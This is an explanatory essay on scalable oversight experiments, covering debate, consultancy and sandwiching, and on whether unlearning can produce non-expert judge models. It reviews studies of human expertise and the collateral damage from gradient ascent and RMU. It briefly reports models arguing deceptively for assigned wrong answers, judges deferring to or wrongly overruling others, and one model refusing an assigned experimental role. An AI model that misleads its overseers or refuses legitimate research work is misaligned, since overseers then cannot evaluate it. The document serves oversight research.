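# Collateral capability loss when knowledge is removed from judge models

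## Why oversight experiments need judges who do not know the subject

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check alone. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF rewards answers that sound true. Researchers have therefore designed protocols that use AI systems to help the supervisor. They test a protocol with a judge, a person or model who reads the arguments of stronger systems and decides which answer is right.

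An oversight experiment is informative only if the judge lacks the specialist knowledge to answer the question alone. Such judges are surprisingly hard to get. One way to make them is to take a capable language model and try to remove only one subject, such as medicine. The removal often damages other knowledge and skills too, and the amount and kind of that damage determine whether the altered model can stand in for a human who never studied medicine.

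### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge. For example, a judge with no medical training might read two models' arguments over whether a new blood-pressure drug is safe for people with kidney disease. The judge cannot evaluate the pharmacology, but if the model arguing that the drug is safe misreports a figure from a trial, its opponent has the knowledge and the incentive to point out the error. Checking one figure is much easier than evaluating a drug. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this approach assumes refuting a lie is easier than telling one that holds up.

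The usual comparison is consultancy. One model argues for one answer, and the judge, who can usually question it, decides whether to believe it. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case of RLHF, with a single untrustworthy expert and nobody to contradict it. In the drug example, the judge might hear only from the model that calls the drug safe, and would have to question it to learn of any unfavourable trial result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an earlier finding that as consultants improve, judges agree with them more and become less accurate.

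Scoring either protocol requires someone who knows the right answer, but the main concern is questions that nobody can grade. Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in full. Non-experts use the protocol under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the specialists or anything they have written. The specialists take part only at the end, when they grade the results.

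Bowman and colleagues use a medical example from Cotra. A language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and uninformed writing about health. The challenge is for people with no clinical training to get only sound advice from it without consulting a clinician. If non-experts using a protocol come close to specialists' accuracy, that is some evidence that the same protocol would help specialists supervise systems beyond their own level. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the specialists with test questions that had known answers, which is cheaper but somewhat less precise.

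Oversight experiments depend on a gap in knowledge between the judge and the model it oversees. If a judge answers 80% of two-option questions correctly before the protocol begins, the protocol can raise its accuracy by at most 20 points. An experimenter who then measures 85% learns little about how that judge would do on questions it could not answer on its own.

### Lay people, hidden passages and weaker models

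The most direct approach is to recruit people who do not know the subject. Their ignorance is genuine, but the experimenter does not control it. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of two tasks, which were answering specialised exam questions and answering questions about long stories under a five-minute limit. In each group, one person working without help far outscored the rest, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both also beat the model's best result. The researchers left them out of the analysis because the sandwiching design needs participants who do worse than the model.

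Human judges are also slow. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 sessions from 19 participants. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five non-programmers judged arguments about code, with ten debates and ten consultancies in each. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Human samples of that size are large enough to compare a few protocols but too small to search through dozens of variants.

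An experimenter can withhold a document from an ordinary judge instead of finding an ignorant one. QuALITY is a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Michael and colleagues turned part of it into a debate task in which the debaters read the story and the judge does not. The stories were public-domain science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotations that the interface marked as genuine, so one round revealed less than 2% of a typical story. General knowledge hardly helps with questions about an invented plot. Consistent with this, judges in 91% of debates began by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%.

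This kind of ignorance is clean but narrow, because the judge lacks only a text. She understands every sentence the debaters quote and could answer the question herself after half an hour with the story. By contrast, someone without medical training who reads a quotation from a trial report may not know what a hazard ratio is, whether the dose was ordinary, or which missing result should worry her. Michael and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not know how their result carries over to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction artificial and argue that the gap between judge and debaters should come from several abilities at once. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage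 shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit is just the retrieval of evidence.

Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges to save money and time. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges included Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. The study took about five million model calls over nine tasks, a scale no panel of people could have matched. But a weaker model is generally less capable. It knows less medicine, and it is also worse at following a long argument or noticing that a debater has changed the subject.

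Some theoretical models do not separate a judge's subject knowledge from its reading skill. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the judge a single capability number κ_J, makes unaided accuracy an increasing function of it, Acc_J = f(κ_J), and requires only that κ_J < max{κ_1, κ_2}, where κ_1 and κ_2 are the capabilities of the two consultants. An excellent reader who never studied medicine and a poor reader who did can have the same κ_J, even though they would judge a drug debate differently.

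*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines transcripts from five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and reports how often the judge had checked the claims when its verdict was correct. Opus 4.5, judging the slightly stronger Opus 4.6, had checked every time. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B had checked in 82% of such cases under consultancy, but in only 31% once a critic joined the exchange. In one of its failures, the critic correctly objected that a program broke when the input n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, included a special case for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and overruled the critic with high confidence. The judge could see the code, so a lack of specialist knowledge did not cause this error. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions a simpler failure from earlier work,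 in which a model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time.

Researchers can also deliberately weaken a judge by restricting its reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) turned off the judge's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and kept its visible reply under fifty words. The judge still had all its knowledge, which makes it nearly the opposite of a lay person listening to a dispute about a drug.

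### Artificial sandwiching and the judge who already knows

Artificial sandwiching replaces the human non-expert with a second language model, constrained so that it can't solve the task alone. For example, a small dialogue model might judge a debate between two larger ones over exam questions, or a model that can take in only a short text might cross-examine one that can take in a whole book. An experiment that needs weeks of preparation with human annotators then runs in hours, so researchers can discard bad protocols early and use human annotators only for the good ones. The constrained model still has to be competent enough to make a real attempt at the human's role.

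The proposal has drawn objections, including from some of its supporters. If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one has no reason to doubt the stronger one's answers, and its best policy is to copy them. Oversight becomes a problem only when the stronger model may mislead. Debate and consultancy address this by instructing a model to defend a wrong answer, but that confines the method to openly adversarial protocols. One suggested alternative is to have a weak chess player learn with the help of a strong program that occasionally recommends a subtly losing move. It is unclear whether this captures anything particular to misaligned AI or merely restates the problem of learning from a noisy source.

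Another criticism is that choosing between two given answers skips the part of sandwiching that some researchers find most interesting, which is getting a person's goals into the AI. On this view, a small model is worth using only if it plays the human's part and the resulting tools also work for humans. The second condition bears directly on the drug debate, because a model judge is informative to the extent that it succeeds and fails where a lay person would.

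Michael and colleagues raised a more practical difficulty. Their stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and GPT-4 had probably read them in training. This was not a problem in their own experiments, where GPT-4 only argued and humans judged. But they warned that anyone who later used a model as the judge might be unable to guarantee that it based its decision on the debate and not on its memory of the story. Later studies did use model judges on long-text reading questions, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

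How much a judge can answer from memory depends on the material. Carro and colleagues asked judges to choose between two statements about scientific and technical developments such as mirror life and quantum computers. Before any debate, lay people chose correctly 48.49% of the time, which is about chance. Models without special instructions were correct 79.58% of the time, and Carro and colleagues think this is probably because their training data contained the facts. Memory seems to be less of a problem with the QuALITY stories. Carro and colleagues describe the model judges in earlier hidden-passage work as starting near chance, though a quotation during the debate might still prompt a model to recall something that the question alone did not. Kenton and colleagues noted that judges may not need the article to answer questions from BoolQ, another set that they used with hidden articles.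 Medicine is about the worst case, because experimenters cannot hide medical knowledge by withholding a document.

Telling the model to be ignorant does not solve this either. Carro and colleagues tried something similar, giving some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, mostly by instruction. Across all their methods, the models' accuracy before debate fell to 51.95%, close to the half that a person who knows nothing about a drug should get right. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy started at about 91% for those given the true belief and about 13% for those given the false one. A judge at 13% has a wrong opinion, or is acting one out. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mixed results may reflect how judges followed conflicting instructions.

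### Taking the subject out of the model

Experimenters would therefore like a judge that reads and reasons like a strong model but knows no medicine. Two techniques might produce one. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. With data filtering, developers leave documents about the subject, or single tokens (words and pieces of words), out of the training text. *UnUnlearning* (2024) notes that under classic definitions, a model that never trained on a subject counts as perfectly unlearned. Filtering that catches everything is thus the standard that unlearning tries to reach without the expense of retraining.

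The removed subject, which researchers call the forget domain, is the knowledge the judge should lack, here medicine. Retained abilities, or the retain domain, are everything the judge should keep, such as English, arithmetic and the ability to see that a debater has dodged a question. Adjacent knowledge is the part of the retain domain that is closely related to the removed subject. For example, lay people know that kidneys filter blood, and a judge who has lost that fact along with the pharmacology will understand little of a debate about kidney disease. The boundary between the two domains is not obvious, since a concept like the hazard ratio could count as medicine or as statistics.

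Collateral loss is any fall in retained abilities that the removal causes. With F for the score on the removed subject and R for the score on some retained ability:

- removal = F before − F after
- collateral loss = R before − R after

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports forgetting in this way, along with the score that remains on retained material. Calculating a loss from that remaining score also requires the score of the unaltered model. R differs for each ability tested, so a small loss on one test can come with a large loss on another.

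Unlearning sometimes damages a model severely. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) shows responses from models after several standard unlearning methods. The models lost knowledge outside the target as well as within it, and their output degenerated into repeated strings of symbols. Yet translation into Spanish could still bring back content that the methods had supposedly removed. A medical judge in that state could not follow the debate but might still know the pharmacology. Subtler losses threaten an experiment more, because anyone would discard a judge that produces strings of symbols. The experimenter may not notice that a judge has become slightly worse at spotting contradictions, and will then blame its wrong verdicts on the debate protocol.

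Closed-book and open-book tests separate what a judge remembers from what it can understand when given a text. The judge answers from memory alone in a closed-book test and receives a text containing the answer in an open-book test. The judge in the drug debate should fail the closed-book test on medicine but pass the open-book test, at least when the text explains its terms.

As of October 2026, no published debate or consultancy experiment appears to have used an unlearned or filtered judge. In the experiments Carro and colleagues review, researchers created the gap between debaters and judges through tasks that need expert knowledge, larger models as debaters, private reasoning, tools, or privileged access to a text, but not by removing knowledge from the judge. The evidence on collateral loss therefore comes from models that researchers altered for other purposes, mostly to prevent misuse.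 A developer who removes knowledge of bomb-making from a model wants that knowledge to stay unavailable even when a user describes the missing concepts in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* argues that this requires continuously suppressing attempts to reintroduce the knowledge, in addition to unlearning. A judge, however, has to reason about an unfamiliar subject once it has been explained, which is what this developer is trying to prevent.

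## What human non-experts lack and what they keep

Experiments on reading and problem solving suggest that non-experts lack more than the facts an expert knows. If they lacked only those facts, a debater could supply them during the debate, and the judge would then reason about the blood-pressure drug nearly as well as a doctor.

### Reading about an unfamiliar subject

Recht and Leslie (1988) divided 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16, according to whether their reading ability and their knowledge of baseball were high or low. The students silently read an account of half an inning of a baseball game, re-enacted the play by moving figures, and retold it in words. After another task, they summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance. Students who knew more about baseball did better on every measure, and Recht and Leslie found no sign that this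 advantage depended on reading ability.

*Some context on context* (2020) draws the usual conclusion that knowing a lot about a topic can compensate for weak reading. Shanahan on Literacy, a site about teaching reading, also notes that reading ability contributed less to success than knowledge did. For a judge model, it matters more that skilled reading did not make up for ignorance of baseball. A fluent language model without medical knowledge would be like the good reader who does not know the game.

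Recht and Leslie could not assign baseball knowledge at random, so the knowledgeable students may also have cared more about the passage. With groups of 16, a modest difference between good and poor readers could easily have gone undetected. The tasks also relied heavily on memory, whereas a judge can usually reread the debate.

In another experiment, second-graders who knew about spiders did better than classmates on questions about a spider passage when they had to infer the answer, but not significantly better when the passage stated it. Similarly, a lay judge in the drug debate could find the creatinine level that a debater quotes without inferring that a rise points to failing kidneys. The evidence on good readers is mixed, however. In one experiment, knowing the topic helped poor readers with the central ideas of a passage but made no difference to good readers, who could apparently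 connect the ideas from the text alone.

### Recognising what kind of problem it is

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles, averaging 8.4 for the PhD students and 8.6 for the undergraduates, but they used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven did the same with two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students paired problems that looked different but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

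In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that paired the same apparatus with different physical laws, including two problems that differed only in the final question. One undergraduate sorted entirely by appearance, with piles for springs, inclined planes and hanging blocks. He put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A debater could exploit this kind of mistake by choosing the right words.

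Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was. The novices almost always circled every word that the graduate students did. In a related task, two physicists inferred features that the text did not state, such as the absence of outside forces, and used them to choose a law. Two undergraduates with A grades almost never did so. In the drug debate, a lay judge and a statistician would both notice that a trial stopped early because the drug seemed to work, but the statistician would also infer that the trial probably overstates the benefit.

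These undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics, so they were not lay people. Some of the comparisons also rest on only one or two participants. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task, with some of the original problems, to three introductory classes and report findings that contrast with those of 1981. Their companion paper, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, examines how expertise is distributed among students in classes of more than a hundred, which a sample of eight cannot show. The 1981 experiments are better evidence that this kind of difference exists than that every novice shows it.

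### Hard questions with access to the web

Web access leaves skilled non-experts far below experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching, which suggests that non-experts lack more than facts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives an accuracy of 65% for PhD-level experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. It attaches these figures to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but the non-expert figure for that subset is reported elsewhere as about 22%, and 34% probably belongs to a larger set. Neither figure is far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which gives some idea of how much a researcher would have to remove from a current model to get a judge comparable to these non-experts.

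*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an even lower starting score on difficult biology tasks, about 5% for novices with ordinary internet access. Novices who could also use language models scored over 17%. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that they understood more biology, since a novice could also improve by copying a model's answers.

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* examined how lay people check an expert's claim. It involved 106 freelancers and 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants ended at 74%, or 73% if they had received research suggestions from GPT-4,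 so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

The non-experts were somewhat sensitive to errors, as they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But even then, they trusted it more after their research than before. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence from someone who would not recognise a contradiction in surgery or contract law. GPT-4 also suggested lines of research, but for the twelve questions it had answered wrongly, specialists thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

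### Non-programmers judging arguments about code

The pilots in the *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* resemble the drug debate because the judges lacked knowledge of a whole subject, not just of a text. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs. The judge had to decide which output was correct, with the help of two debaters or one consultant and a search box. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies on the easier questions, and in eight debates and nine consultancies on the harder ones.

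The judges could follow a good deal that takes no knowledge of programming. One worked through a computation step by step and reached an answer independently. Others caught debaters contradicting themselves. One rejected a consultant who, when pressed for evidence, called its answer metaphorical, and another noticed a consultant claiming that 14 was less than 5.

Judges searched poorly. Several times, a judge searched for only a variable name, not realising that programmers make up such names, whereas a word like "sorted" has a fixed meaning in the language. On average, judges visited fewer than one website per session. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the question was phrased. The consultant was right, but a dishonest one could also have repeated the same evidence.

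Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which looks like a converter between number bases. One of the two options was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. But the function as printed subtracts the base where a converter would divide by it, so it returns 222. The judges may have trusted a plausible description over the actual steps, though two errors are too few to tell.

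The researchers concluded from the high accuracy in consultancy that their setup was not valid. They had wanted models that could exploit a judge's ignorance, but GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to defend a wrong answer or changed sides. A competent liar could invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works, and a judge who relies on spotting contradictions would find none. The researchers also considered an automated judge, but it would have to simulate a smart person who knows nothing about programming, which the post calls "a pretty specific target".

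### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Most lay people know something about most subjects, and they have some idea of how much. Without help, the participants whom Bowman and colleagues kept in their analysis were on average 54% confident on the exam questions, close to their accuracy of 57.2%. On the timed stories, their confidence was more than ten points below their accuracy. Help from a model raised their accuracy on the exam questions to 75.4% and their confidence to 80%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 12. When the group's pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

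Bowman and colleagues credited part of the improvement to tactics such as asking for definitions first and testing each option separately. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts and suggests a simpler strategy, in which participants give the answer if they know it and otherwise accept the model's. In the exam-question conversations, participants sent 4.52 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.60 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. One might expect longer conversations to help if questioning the model exposed its errors. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not with the timed stories, where participants had no prior knowledge. However, harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, and that alone could produce the pattern.

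A rough calculation shows how far the strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Her accuracy without help is then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which gives k ≈ 0.43.

The model on its own also scored 57.2%. If she defers to it on everything she doesn't know, and it is equally accurate on those questions, her accuracy becomes

k + (1 − k) × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

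The measured figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. Still, a person and a model together can do much better than either one alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument.

The strategy depends on having a little subject knowledge and knowing which questions it covers. With k = 0, the participant is only as accurate as the model she defers to, which is 50% in consultancy. Thoroughly removing medical knowledge from a model judge would push its k towards zero, while a lay person who has looked after a relative with kidney disease would know something relevant to the drug debate.

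### The profile a model judge should match

The evidence for the different parts of the human profile is uneven.

| Feature of the non-expert | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts and vocabulary | Evidence | Skilled non-experts score little above chance on GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis; non-programmers searched for variable names |
| Weaker comprehension inside the subject | Indirect evidence | Recht and Leslie tested schoolchildren, and the novices of Chi and colleagues had taken a physics course; the size of the effect on adult judges is unknown |
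| Intact language, arithmetic and everyday inference | Mostly assumed | The judges in the NYU pilots used all three, but nobody compared them with programmers on the same arguments |
| Some awareness of one's own ignorance | Evidence, with limits | The participants of Bowman and colleagues judged their unaided accuracy on exam questions well, but became overconfident with a model's help |
| Ability to learn from an explanation | Assumed for a single debate | Better scores with an assistant may come from deference |

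Human non-experts understand arguments within a subject less well than experts do, so a model that reads medical arguments somewhat less well after losing medical knowledge may match a lay person more closely than one that reads them perfectly. Losing the ability to tell that 14 is greater than 5 does not make the model a closer match, because lay people can still compare numbers.

The ability to learn from an explanation matters most for debate but has the least direct evidence behind it. People learn subjects from teachers over months, while a debate lasts minutes. None of these experiments tested whether lay judges could learn a concept such as the hazard ratio from an explanation and then apply it to a clinical trial they had not yet seen.

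## What unlearning damages besides the removed subject

A language model uses the same weights to predict the next word of a trial report, a recipe and a legal brief, so a method for unlearning medicine has to limit how much its changes affect everything else. The two best-known approaches, gradient ascent and representation misdirection, cause different kinds of damage. Representation misdirection is more selective, but it fails on the kind of text a judge model would have to read.

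### Gradient ascent

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text x of T tokens measures how badly it predicted the tokens that did come next:

L(x; θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the weights. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Gradient ascent takes a text that the model should forget and steps the other way:

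θ_new = θ + η ∇L(x; θ)

where η is a small step size. After enough steps, the model gives very low probability to the true continuation of a medical sentence.

The loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as p approaches zero. Ascent therefore has no natural stopping point and can keep changing weights long after the model has stopped producing medical facts. Most of the tokens in a medical text are not medical, and ascent makes those less likely too. In the sentence "the dose was too high because the kidneys clear the drug slowly", they include "because", "too" and "slowly".

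For a small step, the effect on some other text y is approximately

L(y; θ_new) − L(y; θ) ≈ η ∇L(x; θ) · ∇L(y; θ).

Unlearning one text raises the model's loss on another if the two texts' gradients point in similar directions, meaning that the same weight changes would improve predictions on both. Pharmacology gradients probably overlap a lot with those for general biology, and somewhat with those for any English prose.

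Most versions add a second term to protect other abilities. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested one that can be written as

minimise −E_forget[L(x; θ)] + λ E_retain[KL(p_original ‖ p_θ)].

The first average runs over the unwanted texts and the second over retained texts, which the model should still handle well. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's, and λ sets the weight of this term. The term protects only what the retained texts cover and whatever resembles them. If they contain no statistics, the objective does not directly stop the model from losing its knowledge of the hazard ratio.

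Related methods modify the ascent term. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to unwanted prompts. Negative preference optimisation treats the unwanted text as an answer that people disliked, which makes unlearning more stable.

### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on a model's internal activations rather than its predictions. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU spoils them partway through the model, so the later layers receive nothing useful.

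The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one layer. It draws a random direction u at the start and uses it throughout. With M(t) for the activations at the chosen layer when the model reads token t, the two losses are

L_forget = average over tokens of unwanted text of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens of retained text of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

and training minimises L_forget + α L_retain. The first loss pulls every token of the unwanted text towards the same large, meaningless vector, whatever the token was. The number c sets the size of that vector. The second loss keeps the activations on other text where they were. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and updated only layers 5 to 7.

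The unwanted biology texts were research papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers as retained text, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the unwanted text. As a result, no part of the objective preserves general biology. That knowledge survives only if the model already represents it differently from the papers it is trained to forget.

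An oversight experiment seems to need a model that fails the way a novice does. A model unlearned with RMU fails because its later layers receive noise, and there is no reason to expect its failures to resemble a novice's. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. After further tests, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the direction did not matter. RMU gets the same results with a random direction.

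RMU is fairly selective about when it does this. Li and colleagues tracked activations in a larger model, Yi-34B, and found that after about 200 training steps they grew sharply on the unwanted papers but stayed close to the original on general biology papers, even though those papers were not used in training. However, a debate about a blood-pressure drug would resemble the unwanted text in nearly every turn. The forget loss also applies equally to a word like "creatinine" whether the model has to recall a fact about it or has just read that fact in a debater's quotation. Circuit breaking, a related method, raises the same concern that unlearning could impair reading as well as recall.

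### Test scores before and after

WMDP is a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote it as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge together from Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model that is weak by today's standards, and compared the unlearning method RMU with three earlier ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation, with a minimum score of 1.

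| Model | WMDP biosecurity | Virology (MMLU) | College biology (MMLU) | All of MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 52.4% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 37.4% | 54.2% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8% | 40.3% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 50.2% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

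SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on unwanted text and agree with it elsewhere, while SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the unwanted text. Both come from image classification, so they may have been at a disadvantage here. LLMU did worst, reducing the model's conversation to the lowest possible grade while removing only about four points of biosecurity knowledge. But LLMU's results depend heavily on the set-up. Ko and colleagues applied it to another seven-billion-parameter model, with different unwanted text, and measured a much milder fall on MT-Bench, from 6.70 to 5.08.

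RMU looks far better overall, but it still caused large losses in some subjects. It brought the biosecurity score close to the 25% that guessing would give and lowered the overall MMLU score by one point. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, and the score on WMDP's chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%. On MMLU, college computer science fell by one point, but computer security fell from 65% to 45%, and virology fell to the level of guessing. The overall MMLU score barely reflects these losses, because a 26.5-point fall in one subject out of 57 lowers the average by less than half a point.

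It is debatable whether losing virology counts as damage. Li and colleagues think it does, because they had planned to remove expert-level virology and keep general biology, and they criticise RMU for removing introductory virology too. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that if questions on the retained side depend on the removed material, successful unlearning ought to lower the score on them. In the terms used earlier, the virology questions belong to F if the judge is supposed to know no virology, and to R if it is only supposed to know nothing about weapons. An experimenter has to decide this before the removal, because afterwards it is tempting to describe any loss as intended.

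Even if virology is the removed subject, a score of 25.9% may be too low for a model standing in for a lay person. Someone who lived through the covid pandemic would probably get more than a quarter of introductory virology questions right.

The model may also retain more virology knowledge than its score suggests. The usual test software begins each question with a line that names the subject, and the word "virology" alone could trigger the scrambling. Doshi and Stickland (2024) left the subject's name out of their prompts in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* because including it made models more likely to refuse to answer. It is unknown how much of the drop in the virology score comes from that line.

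### How much a small test can show

The fall in college biology is much harder to interpret. The test has 144 questions, so a single question is worth 0.7 points. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 91 correctly instead of 98. If the 144 questions are a sample of everything one could ask about college biology, the standard error of the original score is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 144) ≈ 0.039,

or about four points. The fall of 4.9 points is barely larger than that.

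This calculation overstates the uncertainty in the change, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. The uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the fall is (b − c)/144, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/144. The published percentages are consistent with seven answers becoming wrong and none becoming right, which would give a standard error of 1.8 points and make the fall fairly convincing. They are also consistent with twenty becoming wrong and thirteen becoming right, in which case the standard error would be 4.0 points and the fall could easily be chance.

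The other two models Li and colleagues tested also did worse in college biology. Yi-34B got seven fewer questions right and Mixtral-8x7B two fewer. A fall in all three models makes chance alone a less likely explanation, though the size of the loss remains unclear. Mixtral's score in college computer science rose by three points, and it is hard to see why removing biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge would improve it. By contrast, the virology loss of 44 out of 166 questions is far beyond sampling error.

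Detecting a small loss would take a much longer test. If unlearning changes one answer in ten, the test needs about 1,000 questions to reduce the standard error of the difference to one percentage point. Almost no MMLU subject has that many. So when a paper reports that a model kept its knowledge of college biology, this usually means only that nobody detected a loss on a short test.

### Removing a whole field

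A medical judge would have to lose much more than its knowledge of biosecurity. Doshi and Stickland tested something closer to that scope by trying to remove all of biology. They used Wikipedia articles on biology as the unwanted text and articles on history, philosophy and physics as the retained text. They counted ten MMLU subjects as biology, including anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, and used the remaining subjects to measure collateral loss.

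The original Llama-3-8B scored 64.1% on the other subjects. It scored 60.7% after LLMU and 54.6% after RMU. RMU therefore lowered its score by almost ten points, compared with one point for Zephyr-7B in the WMDP experiment. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the model, the breadth of the subject and the quality of the unwanted text, and it isn't clear which mattered most.

How Doshi and Stickland chose their models probably contributed to the losses they measured. They adjusted the settings until a model scored below 20% on the removed subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, which took about ten runs for each combination of method, model and dataset. Their results therefore show the loss after moderate tuning, not the smallest loss possible. They also found that performance varied considerably between checkpoints of the same run. MMLU and MT-Bench scores fell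 noticeably in almost every case, except for the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had tuned and released. The drop was particularly bad for Llama-3-8B after LLMU removed the WMDP subjects, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to 51.2% and MT-Bench from 8.07 to 5.17.

The 20% threshold is also a warning sign, because a model that scores well below the 25% expected from guessing is often failing to choose any option. By contrast, a lay person who knows nothing about a drug can still say which side of a debate seems more convincing.

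Doshi and Stickland also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss, and a value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. LLMU's removal of biology raised Zephyr-7B's perplexity from 7.90 to 2.13 × 10⁹. Treating all of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would have given a perplexity of only about 32,000, so the altered model was confidently wrong. Yet it must have passed the thresholds for MMLU and MT-Bench. The loss has no upper limit, so a minority of passages with enormous loss may have dominated the average while the model's chat answers remained tolerable.

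On Llama-3-8B, perplexity and MMLU rank LLMU and RMU in opposite order. Removing biology raised perplexity from 13.6 to 2,870 with LLMU and to 38.6 with RMU, but the LLMU model scored six points higher on the other MMLU subjects. If an experimenter ran only one of these tests, their choice of judge would depend on which one. Doshi and Stickland describe RMU's perplexities as comparable to the originals, which seems generous for 38.6, nearly three times the starting value.

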